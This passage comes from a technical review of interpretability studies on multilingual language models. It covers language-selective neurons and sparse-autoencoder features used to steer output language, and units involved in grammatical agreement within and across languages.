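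A unit's score for French is calculated by ranking the texts from highest activation to lowest and finding, at each French text, the share of texts so far that are French. The score is the average of these shares. If two of four texts are French and they rank first and third, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the score is 0.83. A unit that ranks all the French texts first scores 1. If they rank last, the shares are 1/3 and 2/4, and the score is 0.42, the minimum in this example. A unit that ranks them last still detects French, because its activation is lower on French than on the other texts. Kojima and colleagues therefore selected the 1,000 units with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest. They counted units throughout each layer, not just feed-forward neurons, which gives 1.36 million in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

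While the model wrote, they held the selected units at their median values for the target language. The model started from nothing but a marker for the beginning of a text and wrote 100 texts, which a language-identification program called fastText then classified. The table gives the percentage of texts in the target language, averaged over the six languages:

| Model | No intervention | Highest 1,000 | Lowest 1,000 | Both |
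|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM, 564 million parameters | 9.3 | 80.3 | 38.5 | 88.3 |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 12.3 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 92.7 |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 14.5 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 |

In BLOOM, the lowest-scoring units, most of which LAPE would miss, have as much effect as the highest-scoring ones. Without intervention, LLaMA-2 writes English 83% of the time. Raising the units' activity increases the average for the other five languages from 0.8% to 25%. A random control matters less here than in an ablation, because disturbing arbitrary units can damage a model in any language but is unlikely to make it write German.

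The classifier identifies only the language of a text. One text that XGLM produced with its Spanish units held fixed was just a list of South American countries. In a more demanding test, Kojima and colleagues asked the models to translate English sentences "into a target language" without naming one. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Holding LLaMA-2's German units fixed raised the share of German output from 0% to 66% and BLEU from 2.6 to 17.7. XGLM and BLOOM also produced more German, but their BLEU scores stayed below 2, and XGLM tended to produce the word "Deutsch".

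When the prompt did name German, LLaMA-2 already answered in German 96% of the time. Holding the German units raised this to 99% but made the translations worse, lowering BLEU from 32.8 to 24.4. The units for other languages almost never overrode the prompt, except for the Chinese units, which turned 96% of the requested Japanese translations into Chinese.

In *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the method on chat models that were told which language to use, as they normally are in practice. They gave four models question-answering and summarisation tasks in six languages and counted answers in the wrong language. They report that the intervention reduced the share of such answers by only 0.83 percentage points on average. The individual results they list show an average reduction of about 2.5 points, but most of that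 comes from BLOOMZ in Japanese, where wrong-language answers fell from 72% to 25% on one task and from 85% to 46% on the other. Without those two results, the average is about 0.8. In one LLaMA-2 model's Japanese summaries, the intervention usually made Japanese tokens more probable, but often not enough for one to become the most probable token. It also changed the content of many answers, whether or not their language changed.

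### Adding activity instead of fixing it

Holding a neuron at one value erases whatever its activation would have told later layers about the current word. *Language Arithmetics* instead adds the neuron's average activation on the target language, $b_i$, to its current one:

$$a_i \leftarrow a_i + b_i .$$

If a neuron's activation is 0.2 on one token and 0.9 on the next, and its Japanese average is 1.5, adding the average gives 1.7 and 2.4. Holding the neuron at the average would give 1.5 both times. In the stronger version of the method, the researchers also set the activations of the source language's neurons to zero.

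LAPE was used to select neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Aya-Expanse-32B. The test consisted of six short questions, such as "What is your name?", in 21 languages. An answer counted as a success if it was in the target language. The table shows the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, with LAPE's cutoff at 5%. *DiffMean* adds the difference between the average activation on the target language and the average on the other 20.

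| Intervention on the target's neurons | Alone | With the source's neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| Hold at the average | 32.8% | 42.8% |
| DiffMean | 37.5% | 51.2% |
| Add the average | 43.3% | 55.4% |

Adding to the activations of the target language's neurons works best, and switching off the source language's neurons improves the results of every method. Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German were among the easiest languages to make the model produce, while languages with less training text were harder. The test questions are easy for a model, since a stock phrase is enough to answer most of them.

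The same researchers suppressed the neurons for one language after another while Llama-3.1-8B answered 70 English questions. When they suppressed the English neurons, some answers came out in Spanish, French or Russian. When they suppressed French as well, the output shifted mainly to Russian. After they added Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, the model wrote in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and after they added German, Russian and Arabic, it switched to Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese. They call this switching to other languages a "fallback" mechanism. Some answers stayed in English throughout.

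The order of the fallback languages may partly reflect shared neurons. Related languages have many selected neurons in common, so suppressing French probably weakens Spanish and Italian too, which would favour Russian. Setting the neurons to zero, as in an ordinary ablation, did not produce the effect, so the researchers set them to −1 in Llama and −2.5 in Mistral. Both models use SiLU, whose output never falls below about −0.28. If the intervention acts on the first factor of the gated neuron, as LAPE does, the neurons never take these values on their own. The values reverse the neurons' usual contribution and push the model away from English, so the experiment doesn't show what the model would write if those neurons were absent.

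### How far to raise the neurons

Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, tested several fixed activation values for LAPE neurons in 18 languages and six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The two best values were the maximum and the median of the neuron's average activation per sentence in the target language. By the researchers' measure, these values steered the smaller models successfully in 92% and 91% of cases, respectively.

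The measure is lenient, however. The prompt is an unfinished factual statement in the source language, and the intervention succeeds if it makes the answer in the target language more probable relative to the same answer in the source language. An increase from one in a million to two in a million would count. When Gemma 2 2B was steered from Indonesian to English, raising the activity of the English neurons succeeded on every prompt, but so did setting it to zero, so the measure can't show that higher activity is what favours English.

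Their translation results are better evidence. The table gives BLEU scores for Qwen2.5-7B translating from English, before and after they raised the target language's neurons to the highest sentence average:

| Target language | Not named in the prompt | Named in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| French | 13.75 → 28.15 | 27.24 → 27.08 |
| Indonesian | 1.13 → 25.01 | 21.29 → 23.44 |
| Thai | 0.77 → 7.73 | 8.08 → 7.68 |
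| Swahili | 0.78 → 1.79 | 2.39 → 1.91 |

Raising the activity of language-selective neurons has roughly the same effect as telling the model which language to write in. It increases the French score from 13.75 to about what the model scores when told to write French. It adds almost nothing when the model has already been told, and it doesn't make the model good at Swahili.

Rahmanisa and colleagues also tested commonsense reasoning and regional knowledge. Raising the activity of neurons for the test's own language changed average accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.3 points, depending on the model and benchmark. Raising the activity of another language's neurons lowered average accuracy on the two reasoning benchmarks, by 3.4 to 7.2 points on XWinograd and 1.4 to 6.0 on XCOPA. On the knowledge benchmark, the change was about a point or less. Raising another language's neurons generally did not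 improve performance, though there were some gains between related languages.

### The dispute over cross-lingual transfer

Mondal and colleagues found that raising or training language-selective neurons doesn't help a model with tasks in that language, as it should if those neurons held the model's ability in it. In the models they had trained on English examples of XNLI and XQuAD, they also held the activations of the target language's neurons at their mean or 90th percentile. With LAPE neurons held at the mean, Llama's XNLI accuracy fell by 1.0 point in Vietnamese and rose by 0.2 points in Hindi and 0.4 in Urdu.

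The intervention could seriously harm question answering. In Llama, it cut the share of exactly correct Chinese answers from 56% to 10%. A score for partial overlap with the correct answer fell much less, from 77.5 to 62.8, so the model was often still finding roughly the right passage. Selecting neurons by the second method instead raised the share of exactly correct Chinese answers to 61% but lowered the Hindi score from 38% to 34%.

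Mondal and colleagues also trained the selected neurons using LoRA, which learns a small correction to the existing weights. Accuracy on XNLI stayed within half a point of the original, and training random neurons gave similar results. This is weak evidence about the neurons because the researchers trained the attention layers at the same time, which may have been enough to learn the task. The training examples were also in English, and neurons selective for Hindi or Urdu are by definition mostly inactive on English text, so training could do little to change them.

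*Language Arithmetics* contrasts its results with these. Adding activity to a language's neurons usually improved translation, question answering, reading comprehension and XNLI in that language, and often in related ones. Most effects were neutral or modest, with gains of up to 10–20%. The paper suggests three reasons for the difference: it covers more languages, it adds to the activations instead of replacing them, and it doesn't train the models on the tasks.

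The number of languages can't explain much, because the studies disagree even about Hindi and Urdu on XNLI in the same model. The lack of training matters a great deal more, as the scores for Llama-3.1-8B before any intervention show:

| Test | Mondal and colleagues | *Language Arithmetics* |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Vietnamese (accuracy) | 80.5 | 35.8 |
| XNLI, Hindi (accuracy) | 75.0 | 28.9 |
| XNLI, Urdu (accuracy) | 70.0 | 13.0 |
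| XQuAD, Hindi (partial overlap) | 64.1 | 46.0 |
| XQuAD, Chinese (partial overlap) | 77.5 | 35.5 |

XNLI has three answers, so random guessing would score 33.3%. The untrained model scores barely above that in Vietnamese and far below it in Urdu, most likely because it often fails to give any of the three answers. Raising neuron activity could therefore improve the score just by getting the model to answer in the required form. Hindi and Urdu scores also improved when the researchers activated the neurons of almost any other language, which would be unexpected if the gain came from better access to Hindi or Urdu.

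The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Holding neurons at a fixed value does not help a model that has learned the task, while adding activity sometimes helps one that has not. Neither study tested the additive method on Mondal and colleagues' trained models, so it is unclear whether the method of intervention also matters. *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that its intervention improves accuracy over both the unmodified model and Mondal and colleagues' mean replacement. The gains are smaller in Qwen, which the paper attributes to Qwen's stronger initial multilingual performance. This also fits the idea that these interventions mostly help models that start from a low score.

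### The same tests on sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers have run the same tests on features, which tend to respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons do. Some features respond to a grammatical category in many languages, while others respond mainly to one language.

In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) looked for language-specific features in two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, covering ten languages. They scored each feature by its average activation on one language minus its average on the others. In most languages, one feature scored far higher than the rest.

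They first tested necessity with *directional ablation*, which is the projection from amnesic probing with the feature's direction $\hat d$ (scaled to length one) in place of a probe's weights:

$$x' = x - \hat d\,\hat d^{\top} x .$$

This removes everything along the direction, including what other features contribute, so it can remove more than setting the one feature to zero would. Removing a language's top two features at a single layer raised the loss (the average negative log-likelihood) on that language much more than on the others. In some layers, removing two French features together raised the loss on French by more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone, as one would expect if either feature could partly compensate for the other.

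Deng and colleagues also tested whether the features respond only to particular tokens by placing a French or Korean noun at the end of a Spanish sentence. The Spanish feature was more active on the noun in this context than on the noun alone, and the feature for the noun's own language was less active. The noun was the same in both cases, so these features also respond to the language of the surrounding text. The test used only five base sentences per language.

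They used the features to gate steering, adding a vector that pushes the model from one language to another only at tokens where the source language's features were active. Gated steering at three layers had a higher success rate than ordinary steering at one layer in 21 of 27 combinations of model and language. Because the added vector is a difference of averages rather than a feature, this shows that features are useful for deciding where to intervene. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) tests sufficiency more directly. Changing one feature per language produced output in the target language in up to 90% of cases.

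Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, adapted LAPE to features and found 540 language-specific ones among two million in Llama 3.2 1B. Some clearly respond to topics: a Thai feature responds to the word for Thailand, and a Korean one to King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. Suppressing a language's features raised perplexity mainly on that language, and affected other languages less than suppressing neurons did. Raising them barely changed perplexity on that language, presumably because its text already activates them, but could greatly increase perplexity on other languages. Stronger steering produced more output in the target language but made more of it incoherent.

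Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, identified a language's features using only 100 sentences in that language. They kept the features that were active in every sentence, then discarded those that were also active in every one of 100 sequences of random tokens. The discarded features respond to things like punctuation and spacing. In Llama 3.1 8B this usually left fewer than five features per language. They then removed the top two, one layer at a time, using Deng and colleagues' formula. The loss rose substantially on the target language and hardly at all on the others, with larger effects in later layers.

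English was the exception, with a near-zero effect in most layers. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model's English is tied to its general concepts and therefore spread over many features. Their filter may also be responsible. It draws random tokens from the model's vocabulary, which contains many fragments of English words, so it could discard English features along with the general ones. Andrylie and colleagues used a method without random tokens and also found that English behaved differently, so the filter is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Removing these few features has little effect on English, but the model may still have other components that English depends on.

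For steering, Wong and colleagues combined the features into one vector and used Kojima and colleagues' translation prompt, which does not name the target language. The average score over three models, calculated as success rate times BLEU, was 21.8, compared with 20.5 for DiffMean and 30.8 for naming the language in the prompt. Even a single feature gave strong results in Llama. When the models read an English passage and had to answer questions about it in another language, steering gave an average overlap score of 19.4, compared with 10.8 for an instruction. The instructed models almost always answered in English.

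### Control over the output language and knowledge of it

Steering with a single feature adds the same vector at every token. That vector can't supply the Portuguese word for "bread" at one position and the word for "train" at another, so the vocabulary and grammar must come from the rest of the network. Such an experiment finds a way to control the output language. The evidence from gated neurons is less clear, because forcing one factor of a neuron leaves the other varying with the text, and that second factor could carry some information about particular words.

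If these neurons did hold the model's knowledge of a language, raising them should work about as well as asking for that language. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) allows this comparison for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 70 open-ended questions in 32 languages. Its score, out of 100, is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the target language and their relevance to the question, as graded by another model:

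| Target language | Instruction in English | LAPE neurons | DiffMean |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 70.6 | 96.5 | 95.4 |
| Chinese | 60.4 | 96.2 | 97.6 |
| Swahili | 83.8 | 52.7 | 49.8 |
| Georgian | 80.3 | 27.4 | 32.9 |
| Maltese | 68.7 | 20.8 | 15.6 |
| Tibetan | 33.5 | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| Average of all 32 | 67.7 | 80.1 | 84.5 |

Steering does better on average, partly because the researchers searched for the best layer and strength but did not try many wordings of the instruction. DiffMean now outperforms the neuron interventions, possibly because it acts on the whole residual stream here, whereas in *Language Arithmetics* its results depend on how many neurons are selected.

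The rows for Georgian and Maltese are the most informative because the model can write relevant answers in both languages when asked, so it has the knowledge it needs, but raising the neurons that LAPE finds for them mostly fails to produce such answers. The number of neurons found for a language doesn't predict its score either. *Language Arithmetics* found 1,492 neurons for Tibetan in the base version of this model, more than for any other language it tested, and only 61 for English. Yet with LAPE neurons, Tibetan has the lowest score of the 32 languages and English the highest, at 98.8. English may need few neurons of its own because this model tends to write English once the signals for other languages are off.

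## Interventions on grammar within and across languages

Researchers also use interventions to find the parts of a network that control grammar. Most of these interventions concern agreement, because it has a clear right answer. In "the boys near the car ___ the guy", the verb must be "greet" because "boys" is plural. A researcher can intervene on a unit and check whether the model still gives "greet" a higher probability than "greets".

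### Two units for number in an older kind of network

Single units can matter a great deal for agreement, at least in a non-transformer network. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied an English LSTM, which reads a sentence one word at a time and carries information forward in memory cells. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn.

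Removing either of two units had an unusually large effect on accuracy. Without unit 776, which mattered only for plural subjects, accuracy on sentences like the one above fell from 92.0% to 48.0%, about the level of guessing between two verb forms. Without unit 988, which mattered only for singular subjects, accuracy on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets the guy" fell from 87.2% to 54.2%.

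A third unit, 1150, helps explain how the model retains the subject's number despite the distracting noun. It is active from the subject to the verb, and its connections make the two number units keep their stored value and block new input, which protects the number of "boy" when the model reads "cars".

Removing any one unit did not, however, harm accuracy on shorter sentences such as "the boy greets the guy". The network has at least ten other units that encode whether the most recent noun is singular or plural, and removing all ten lowered accuracy on these sentences more than removing ten random units did.

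### Swapping singular for plural in transformers

When a transformer predicts a verb, attention can go back to the subject, so the model doesn't need to carry the subject's number forward in a memory cell. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen looked for agreement units in two multilingual transformers. Multilingual BERT fills in a masked word from the context on both sides, while XGLM predicts text from left to right. They also tested separate BERT-style models for English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish.

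Their method is *causal mediation analysis*, which measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through one component. For a prompt such as "The doctor near the cars", they started with the ratio of the wrong verb form to the right one:

$$y = \frac{p(\text{observe})}{p(\text{observes})} .$$

A model that handles agreement correctly has a *y* below 1. Changing "doctor" to "doctors" makes "observe" the right form, which should raise *y* above 1. The relative change in *y* is the *total effect* of the swap.

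To isolate one unit *z*, they kept the singular prompt but gave the unit the activation it has on the plural prompt. If $y_z$ is the ratio after this replacement, the unit's *natural indirect effect* is

$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y_z - y}{y}\right],$$

averaged over prompts and verbs. Suppose *y* is 0.2 for the intact model and rises to 0.5 when the unit takes its plural value. The effect is (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.2 = 1.5. A unit that plays no part scores zero, and a negative score means that the replacement moved the model further towards the singular verb. The effect is called "natural" because the new activation comes from a real sentence.

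Because the score is relative, it can make small changes look large when the model is confident. A rise in *y* from 0.01 to 0.025 also scores 1.5, but it raises the plural verb's share of the two probabilities only from 1% to 2.4%, compared with 17% to 33% in the first example.

Mueller and colleagues count 9,984 neurons in multilingual BERT, which is 768 for each of its 12 layers and its embedding layer. What they call neurons are therefore hidden-state units.

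In every language, the curve showing the effects of the top 5% of units in each layer had one shape when the subject and verb were adjacent and another when other words separated them. The curves were more alike across languages within a multilingual model than between separate monolingual models. This suggests that a multilingual model handles agreement in the same layers for each language, but it could still use different units in those layers.

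Mueller and colleagues compared the 30 units with the largest effects for each sentence type in each language. Within English, different sentence types shared many of these units. The agreement units barely overlapped with those that mattered for common word pairs, such as "police officer", or for typical descriptions, such as a red apple. Agreement units overlapped much less between languages than within English. The overlap between languages was significant for all sentence types in XGLM, but only for some types of long-distance agreement in multilingual BERT. They conclude that XGLM has some agreement units that work across languages, though most are specific to a single language.

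A statistically significant overlap can still be very small. Two random sets of 30 from XGLM's 25,600 units would share at least one unit only about 3.5% of the time, so a single shared unit could be significant at the usual 5% level. In multilingual BERT, which has fewer units, the figure is 8.6%, so one shared unit would not be enough. The percentage of shared units is also generally higher in XGLM, so the number of units doesn't fully explain the contrast between the models.

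Some of the overlap may come from vocabulary. When Mueller and colleagues replaced the English nouns and verbs with shorter, more common ones, the top 30 units for the same type of sentence changed noticeably, though the overlap remained significant. English and French, which share many words, also had the most units in common. The method needs single-token subjects and verbs, so it covers only frequent words in languages with a lot of training text.

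Mueller and colleagues also gave larger and larger groups of units their plural values at once, starting with the units that had the largest effects. For simple agreement in multilingual BERT, the indirect effect peaked at about 340. Once all units had their plural values, which is the same as changing the prompt, the effect was close to zero, so many other units must push the model away from the correct verb. Tests of sufficiency can therefore be misleading, because a selected group of units can produce a much stronger preference than the whole model does.

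In XGLM, the effect for agreement across a relative clause ("the farmers that the parent loves confuse...") kept growing with almost every group added. Long-distance agreement therefore seems to involve most of XGLM's units, while simple agreement depends on fewer. The LSTM, by contrast, had two units for long-distance agreement and a more distributed code for short-distance agreement.

This is better evidence than the overlap that Stańczak and colleagues found with probes, because Mueller and colleagues chose units by their effect on the model's predictions. But every replacement activation came from a sentence in the same language. They could have tested whether a unit represents "plural" the same way in two languages by copying its activation from a French plural sentence into an English singular one.

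### Units that respond to correct sentences

Later work covers more grammatical rules and larger models, using a method from neuroscience. Researchers find the brain's language areas by comparing its responses to sentences and to lists of non-words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this *localizer* to language models, with 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. They recorded each unit's activation at the output of every layer and compared the two conditions with Welch's t-test:

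$$t = \frac{\bar a_1 - \bar a_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}} ,$$

where $\bar a$ is the average size of the activation in a condition, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ the number of texts. They selected the 1% of units with the highest *t*. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 4,096 coordinates each, or 131,072 hidden-state units, so the selection contains 1,310.

When the selected units were zeroed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool". With the same number of random units zeroed, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Across ten models, zeroing just 0.125% of the units clearly lowered performance on three language benchmarks.

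In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used the same procedure to compare grammatical with ungrammatical sentences. For English, they used BLiMP, a benchmark of 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. A pair for subject-verb agreement might be "The boys greet Pat" and "The boys greets Pat". They tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters and again selected 1% of the hidden-state units for each phenomenon, based on activations at the last token.

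The test favours units with a consistent difference, even a small one. If a unit averages 1.2 on 500 correct sentences and 1.0 on 500 incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each, *t* is 6.3. The localizer finds units that are more strongly active, in either direction, after a correct sentence than after an incorrect one. Mueller and colleagues looked for a different kind of unit. A unit that is active whenever the subject is plural would respond equally to both sentences about the boys, so the localizer would miss it.

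The selection is consistent across pairs. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected units separately on each half of the pairs, the two sets shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon. When they instead used correct sentences randomly labelled as correct or incorrect, the overlap was 1.03%, about the level expected by chance.

To test whether the models need these units, the researchers used half of the pairs to select the units, set those units to zero, and measured accuracy on the other half. A model is accurate on a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 points, compared with 1.68 points for random units. The drop varied widely between models. It was 20.91 points in Gemma-3-4B, 12.72 in Mistral-7B and 0.76 in DeepSeek-7B. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average drop was 3.9 points.

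The advantage over random units also depends on how many units are removed and what replaces them. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in points:

| Units changed | New value | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% | Zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| 1% | Overall mean | 7.88 | 5.82 |

Removing a random 5% of the units is nearly as harmful as removing the selected 5%. In the last row, replacing the values of random units does more than three times as much damage as setting them to zero. The replacement value was the average over all units in all layers, a single number for each phenomenon in each model, which may be far from a given unit's normal value. This average is close to zero in most of the models, so the additional damage probably comes mainly from the others, such as GPT2-XL.

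Kryvosheieva and colleagues ablated the units selected for each of 67 grammatical phenomena, but tested the effect only on that same phenomenon. Because they didn't test the other 66, the ablations can't distinguish units for a particular rule from units required for all sentences.

To study how grammatical rules relate to each other, Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared the sets of units selected for each rule. Two kinds of subject-verb agreement shared an average of 40.29% of their units, and two kinds of agreement between determiner and noun ("this boy", "these boys") shared 68.91%. Sets for different categories of agreement overlapped by 15% to 23%, while sets for agreement overlapped with those for other phenomena by 6% to 8%. The researchers conclude that agreement is a real category for the models.

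One of their controls weakens this conclusion. They replaced nouns or verbs in correct sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the grammar intact. The units that distinguished the original sentences from these versions overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%. They take this as evidence that agreement units mainly respond to syntax, because categories of agreement overlap more with each other. But the figure is close to the lower end of the range for those categories, and about twice the overlap between agreement and other grammatical rules. Some of the shared units may respond to any unexpected word.

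### Overlap between languages

The comparison between languages uses only Gemma, which supports more than 140 languages. Each set of agreement units contains 870 of the model's 87,040 hidden-state units, or about 1%. The sets for Russian and English overlapped by an average of 9.99% (about 87 units), and those for Chinese and English by 2.22% (about 19 units). Two random sets of this size would share about 9 units.

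The low figure for Chinese may be due more to the rules tested than to the model. Chinese verbs do not agree with their subjects. The Chinese benchmark tests the number and gender of pronouns and the choice of classifier, a word that goes between a number and a noun and depends on properties such as the shape of the object. These rules are less like English agreement than the Russian rules are.

A second benchmark avoids this problem by testing only number agreement between subject and verb, in 90 languages. The overlap between two languages' units ranged from 71.84% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton. Among the 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that pairs scored as more syntactically similar had more units in common.

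Similar words, endings or scripts could also explain the overlap, since languages with similar syntax are often related. Script could matter a lot, given how much the language-selective neurons in earlier experiments changed with spelling. The number of test sentences may also affect the measured overlap. On an English benchmark with only 40 pairs, the units selected on one half agreed poorly with those selected on the other, so a language with few test pairs would appear to share fewer units with every other language.

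Kryvosheieva and colleagues did no ablations in the cross-lingual part of the study, so they did not test whether removing the Russian agreement units affects the model's performance on English, or the reverse. The results therefore don't show whether the model needs the 87 shared units in either language. They describe their analyses as "primarily correlational" and call for further interventions on the shared units.

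### Attribution patching and shared features

Individual units often respond to several unrelated things, so Brinkmann and colleagues intervened on sparse-autoencoder features instead. They studied Llama-3-8B, whose training text is mostly English, and Aya-23-8B, which was trained for 23 languages. They trained an autoencoder on each model's residual stream after layer 16. They also trained a linear probe on the same layer for each combination of language and grammatical concept, such as gender in French.

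Each autoencoder has about 33,000 features. Activation patching would need a separate run for every one of them, so they used *attribution patching*, which estimates all the indirect effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass. The backward pass computes how steeply the measured output $m$ changes with each activation $a$. The estimate is this slope multiplied by the change in activation:

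$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \nabla_a m\,\big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}) .$$

Here $a_{\text{clean}}$ is the activation on the original prompt and $a_{\text{patch}}$ is the activation on a contrasting one. If a feature's activation is 2 on "The dog" and 5 on "The dogs", and the slope is 0.4, the estimated effect is 0.4 × (5 − 2) = 1.2.

The estimate is exact only if the slope stays the same between the two activations. Suppose $m = a^2$ and the activation $a$ goes from 1 to 3. The true change in $m$ is 8, but the slope at 1 is 2, which gives an estimate of 4. Brinkmann and colleagues used a version that takes more computation, averaging the slope at ten evenly spaced points between the two activations. In this example, multiplying that average by the change in activation gives 8.4.

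For each concept in each language, they selected the 32 features with the largest effects. They measured the overlap between two languages as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both sets. The overlap reached 50% for some concepts, which means the two languages shared about 21 of their 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Llama and Aya had similar amounts of sharing, so it doesn't seem to require a balanced training set.

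The features were fairly specific to their concepts. The feature sets for different grammatical values, such as past tense and plural number, overlapped by 13.9% on average. The sets for singular and masculine overlapped by 40.6%, perhaps because words like the French pronoun *il* express both.

Brinkmann and colleagues then ablated every feature among the top 32 in at least two languages. In Llama, the probes' average accuracy fell to 61%. Ablating only the quarter of these features that were influential in the most languages lowered it to 64%, so a small group of widely shared features accounts for most of the probes' performance.

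The autoencoders may exaggerate how much the languages share, because they were trained on The Pile, a collection of mostly English text. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced Llama's real activations, the model kept 93% of its performance on English but only 81% on Chinese, on a scale where zero is its performance with the activations erased. Information specific to Chinese is more likely to end up in the reconstruction error, where a search for features can't find it.

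### Scoring by a probe and scoring by the output

In both the search for features and the ablation, the measured output was the score of a probe. This is much weaker evidence than a change in what the model writes. A linear probe's score for an activation vector $x$ is $w \cdot x + c$, so an autoencoder feature with direction $v_i$ contributes exactly

$$f_i\,(w \cdot v_i)$$

to the score. If the feature's strength $f_i$ is 3 and $w \cdot v_i$ is 0.5, ablating it lowers the score by 1.5. This is also why the slope is constant here, and attribution patching makes no error.

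This calculation doesn't involve layers 17 to 32. The ablation therefore shows that probes for different languages rely on the same directions in layer 16, but not that Llama uses those directions to choose a verb, because the result doesn't depend on which verb Llama would choose. The usual objection to probes, that they may find information the model doesn't use, also applies to the ablation.

Brinkmann and colleagues informally observed that some features with a large effect on a probe did not have a comparable effect on the text the model generated.

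Their translation experiment is stronger because it does change the text. They had the model translate between English, French, German and Turkish, and chose one shared feature each for tense, number and gender based on what activated it. While the model wrote, they set the chosen feature to a multiple of its highest normal activation. If the tense feature represents tense in every language, the same intervention should change the tense of both French and German translations.

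Intervening on a single feature was often enough to change the grammar as intended, for example from a masculine to a feminine pronoun, but for some concepts it was often insufficient. The intervention rarely changed the other grammatical concepts the researchers tested. However, extreme activations could produce nonsense, such as endless repetition of one token, and the researchers had to tune the strength for each concept and language.

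They used the probes again to measure success and side effects, this time more defensibly. The model generated a translation with the feature raised, then processed it in a new run without any intervention, and the probe classified the result. A changed label therefore reflects a change in the text. The label could still be misleading if the text is garbled, since the probe must label even nonsense. A grammatical parser or a speaker of the language would have been a better check.

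This experiment is more direct evidence of shared grammar than the overlap studies, because the same feature affects what the model writes in several languages. It shows that the feature can control tense or number when researchers push it well outside its normal range. To learn whether the model normally depends on the feature, they would have to remove it and check whether the translations lose the correct tense.

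### Grammar units in models primed with another language

Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained their own models in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* to control which languages each one learned and when. Each was a 12-layer GPT-2 model that learned English and one of 15 other languages. English training began either at the start or after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 of the 64,000 training steps. A later start gives the first language more influence but also leaves less time to learn English.

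They tested the models on BLiMP with and without *priming*, which means placing other text before the test sentence. The prime was the correct English sentence translated into the model's first language. Primes in German, French or Spanish tended to correct the model's mistakes, while primes in distant languages such as Japanese, Korean or Thai tended to introduce new ones.

Issam and colleagues identified grammar units with the same comparison of correct and incorrect sentences, applied separately to feed-forward neurons and to units inside the attention component. They zeroed the top 5% of each. Without a prime, this lowered accuracy by about 3 points, while zeroing random units lowered it by less than 1 point. The models originally scored above 70%, and guessing would give 50%, so most of their grammatical ability remained.

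They also zeroed hidden-state units, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues had done. Without a prime, zeroing the selected units did no more damage than zeroing random ones. This resembles the weak result for DeepSeek and makes it harder to treat the average of 7.61 points as typical of language models.

With a prime, removing the selected hidden-state units lowered accuracy by nearly 5 points. Issam and colleagues relate this to the location of the grammar units, which are mostly in layers 5 to 7 without a prime but concentrated in layers 10 and 11 with one. Later layers can often compensate for damage to earlier ones, but almost nothing remains after layer 11 to compensate. Removing random hidden-state units also became more harmful after priming, so part of the increase in harm is not specific to grammar.

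The most informative result is a difference between attention units and feed-forward neurons. If attention carries the influence of the prime, removing grammar units from attention should do more harm when the prime is helpful and less when it is misleading. The researchers subtracted the damage without a prime from the damage with one, and compared the result with each first language's syntactic distance from English. For attention units, the rank correlation was −0.73 in the models that started English last. The closer the first language was to English, the more damage ablation tended to do with a prime relative to without one. Feed-forward neurons showed no significant correlation at any stage. This is evidence that attention brings in information from the other language, at least in these small models.

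It is less clear that the information is grammatical. A prime with the same type of grammar but different words helped less than a translation and hardly more than an unrelated sentence. When Issam and colleagues scrambled the words of the translation, it still corrected about as many mistakes but caused many more new ones. Much of the benefit may therefore come from recognising the same words in another language.

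Script also affects the transfer. The researchers trained new models on romanized text for the seven languages that do not use the Latin alphabet, and primes then corrected more mistakes than they had in the original scripts. The languages and their syntax had not changed, so syntactic similarity can't be the only influence on how much one language helps with another.

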